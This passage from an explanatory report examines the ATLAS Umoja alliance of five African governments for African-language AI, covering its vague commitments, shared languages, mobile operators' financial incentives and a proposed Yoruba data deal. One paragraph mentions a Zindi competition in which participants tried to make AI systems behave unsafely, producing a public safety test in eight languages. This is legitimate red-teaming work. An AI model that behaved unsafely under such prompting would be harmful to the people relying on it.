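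The statement contains no budget, deadline, list of languages or terms for sharing data. It also doesn't specify who makes decisions or what a government has to contribute to be a member, so nobody could show that a partner had broken its promise.

Awarri's founder, Silas Adekunle, offered to "contribute lessons from N-ATLAS", but he did not offer its underlying recordings of thousands of people, which remain unpublished. The N-ATLAS licence covers only up to 1,000 monthly users, so Benin's government would also need separate permission to use the Yoruba speech recogniser in a large public service.

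The five countries also have few large languages in common:

| Country | Main language of government | National AI strategy, according to the OECD (April 2026) | Example of an African language shared with another member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benin | French | Adopted 2023 | Yoruba, with Nigeria |
| Kenya | English | Adopted 2025 | – |
| Namibia | English | Not listed | – |
| Nigeria | English | Adopted 2025 | Yoruba, with Benin |
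| Togo | French | In preparation | Gen, with Benin |

Kenya would gain more from sharing Kiswahili data with Tanzania, and Nigeria from sharing Hausa data with Niger, but neither neighbour is a member. The current group is better suited to sharing tools and experience than to splitting the cost of recordings.

### What has happened since the launch

There seems to be no public record of a dataset, model or shared fund under the ATLAS Umoja name as of early December 2026. The alliance was then just over four months old, which is too little time to record and transcribe much speech but enough to publish a work plan or a data-sharing agreement.

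The GSMA has moved the earlier coalition's activities to ATLAS Umoja, according to its *In Africa. By Africa. For Africa*. The alliance has therefore taken over a project that already had a product. It may also have inherited partners such as Masakhane's Hub and Lelapa AI, which belonged to the coalition but are not named in the launch statement. Their absence from the alliance would matter because both have more experience with African language data than most of the governments.

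Some members have acted separately. Togo asked its citizens for texts and recordings in October. In the same month, UNDP and the GSMA began the partnership on computing access that Whitehead reported. Telecompaper's *UNDP and GSMA partner to foster African AI innovation* reports that the partnership also aims to advance African language models and turn early trials into commercially viable services. Neither step shows that the five governments are sharing anything.

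Zindi and the GSMA had worked together before the launch. tech.africa's *Five African governments back African-language AI push* (2026) reports that Zindi ran a competition in which people tried to make AI systems behave unsafely. The 42,000 attempts became a public test of AI safety in eight African languages. Such a competition suits an international alliance because speakers in different countries can take part before their governments agree on a budget.

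### What mobile operators bring, and what they want

Mobile operators can reach people whom most AI companies can't. They already have millions of customers with basic phones and can offer a service by call or text message without an internet connection, as Rwanda did with its Covid-19 chatbot. They can also charge a few cents from a customer's airtime, which is much easier than asking a farmer for a bank card.

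The operators may also have useful speech data. Their call-centre staff talk every day on bad lines to older and rural customers, who are missing from most of the new datasets. The partners have not offered recordings of these calls, and the operators would need the callers' consent to use them for AI.

In ITWeb Africa's *Africa launches AI initiative for languages*, the GSMA points out that network coverage has grown, but poor digital skills and a lack of local content still keep people offline. Operators have a financial interest in changing this, because they have already paid for masts in villages and earn more if assistants in local languages bring more people there online.

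This gives operators a reason to pay for languages with many speakers. Suppose a voice assistant leads 100,000 people to spend an extra dollar a month. The operator takes in $1.2 million a year, far more than the $49,000 cost of 200 hours of recordings. If the language has only 2,000 potential customers, the operator takes in $24,000 a year and needs about two years to recover the cost of the recordings, before paying to run the service. The coalition's terms of reference include the principle "No Language Left Behind", but operators have a financial incentive to choose the same widely spoken languages that companies already favour.

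An operator may also prefer to keep a good speech recogniser to itself, because it could draw customers from rivals. The ministries in the alliance help regulate the industry that the GSMA represents, and at the Abuja conference the GSMA was also discussing spectrum and satellite licensing with governments. This overlap is a good reason to publish who pays for what, although there is no sign that the GSMA offered language technology in exchange for favourable rules.

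### What governments could usefully agree

In March 2026, government representatives and experts from 12 African countries met in Nairobi to discuss AI policy at a workshop organised by the OECD with the French development agency and the British government. Participants concluded that most countries can neither build all their own models nor rely entirely on commercial ones. They thought countries would do better to combine local data with a few models for particular purposes, and to put more effort into useful services than into building the largest models. These conclusions reflect the views of officials and experts and do not come from a test of different policies, but they fit the experience of Rwanda and Nigeria.

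The workshop also identified problems an alliance would have to address. Institutions are often reluctant or unable to share their data, and different projects build similar systems without common standards. Funding for maintenance often runs out after the pilot stage. Small farmers have little willingness or ability to pay for AI advice, which makes the operators' airtime billing less valuable than it first appears. The OECD recommends sharing computing facilities, tests and rules for moving data across borders, and having each government name an official responsible for regional cooperation.

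In a small first agreement, Nigeria and Benin could each pay about $24,400 for 100 hours of Yoruba speech, using the same transcription rules and open licence. Each would get 200 hours covering both countries' accents, and they could set aside 5% of the recordings as a shared test set. Kenya and Namibia would gain little from the Yoruba recordings, but they could reuse the recording app, the consent forms and the contract.
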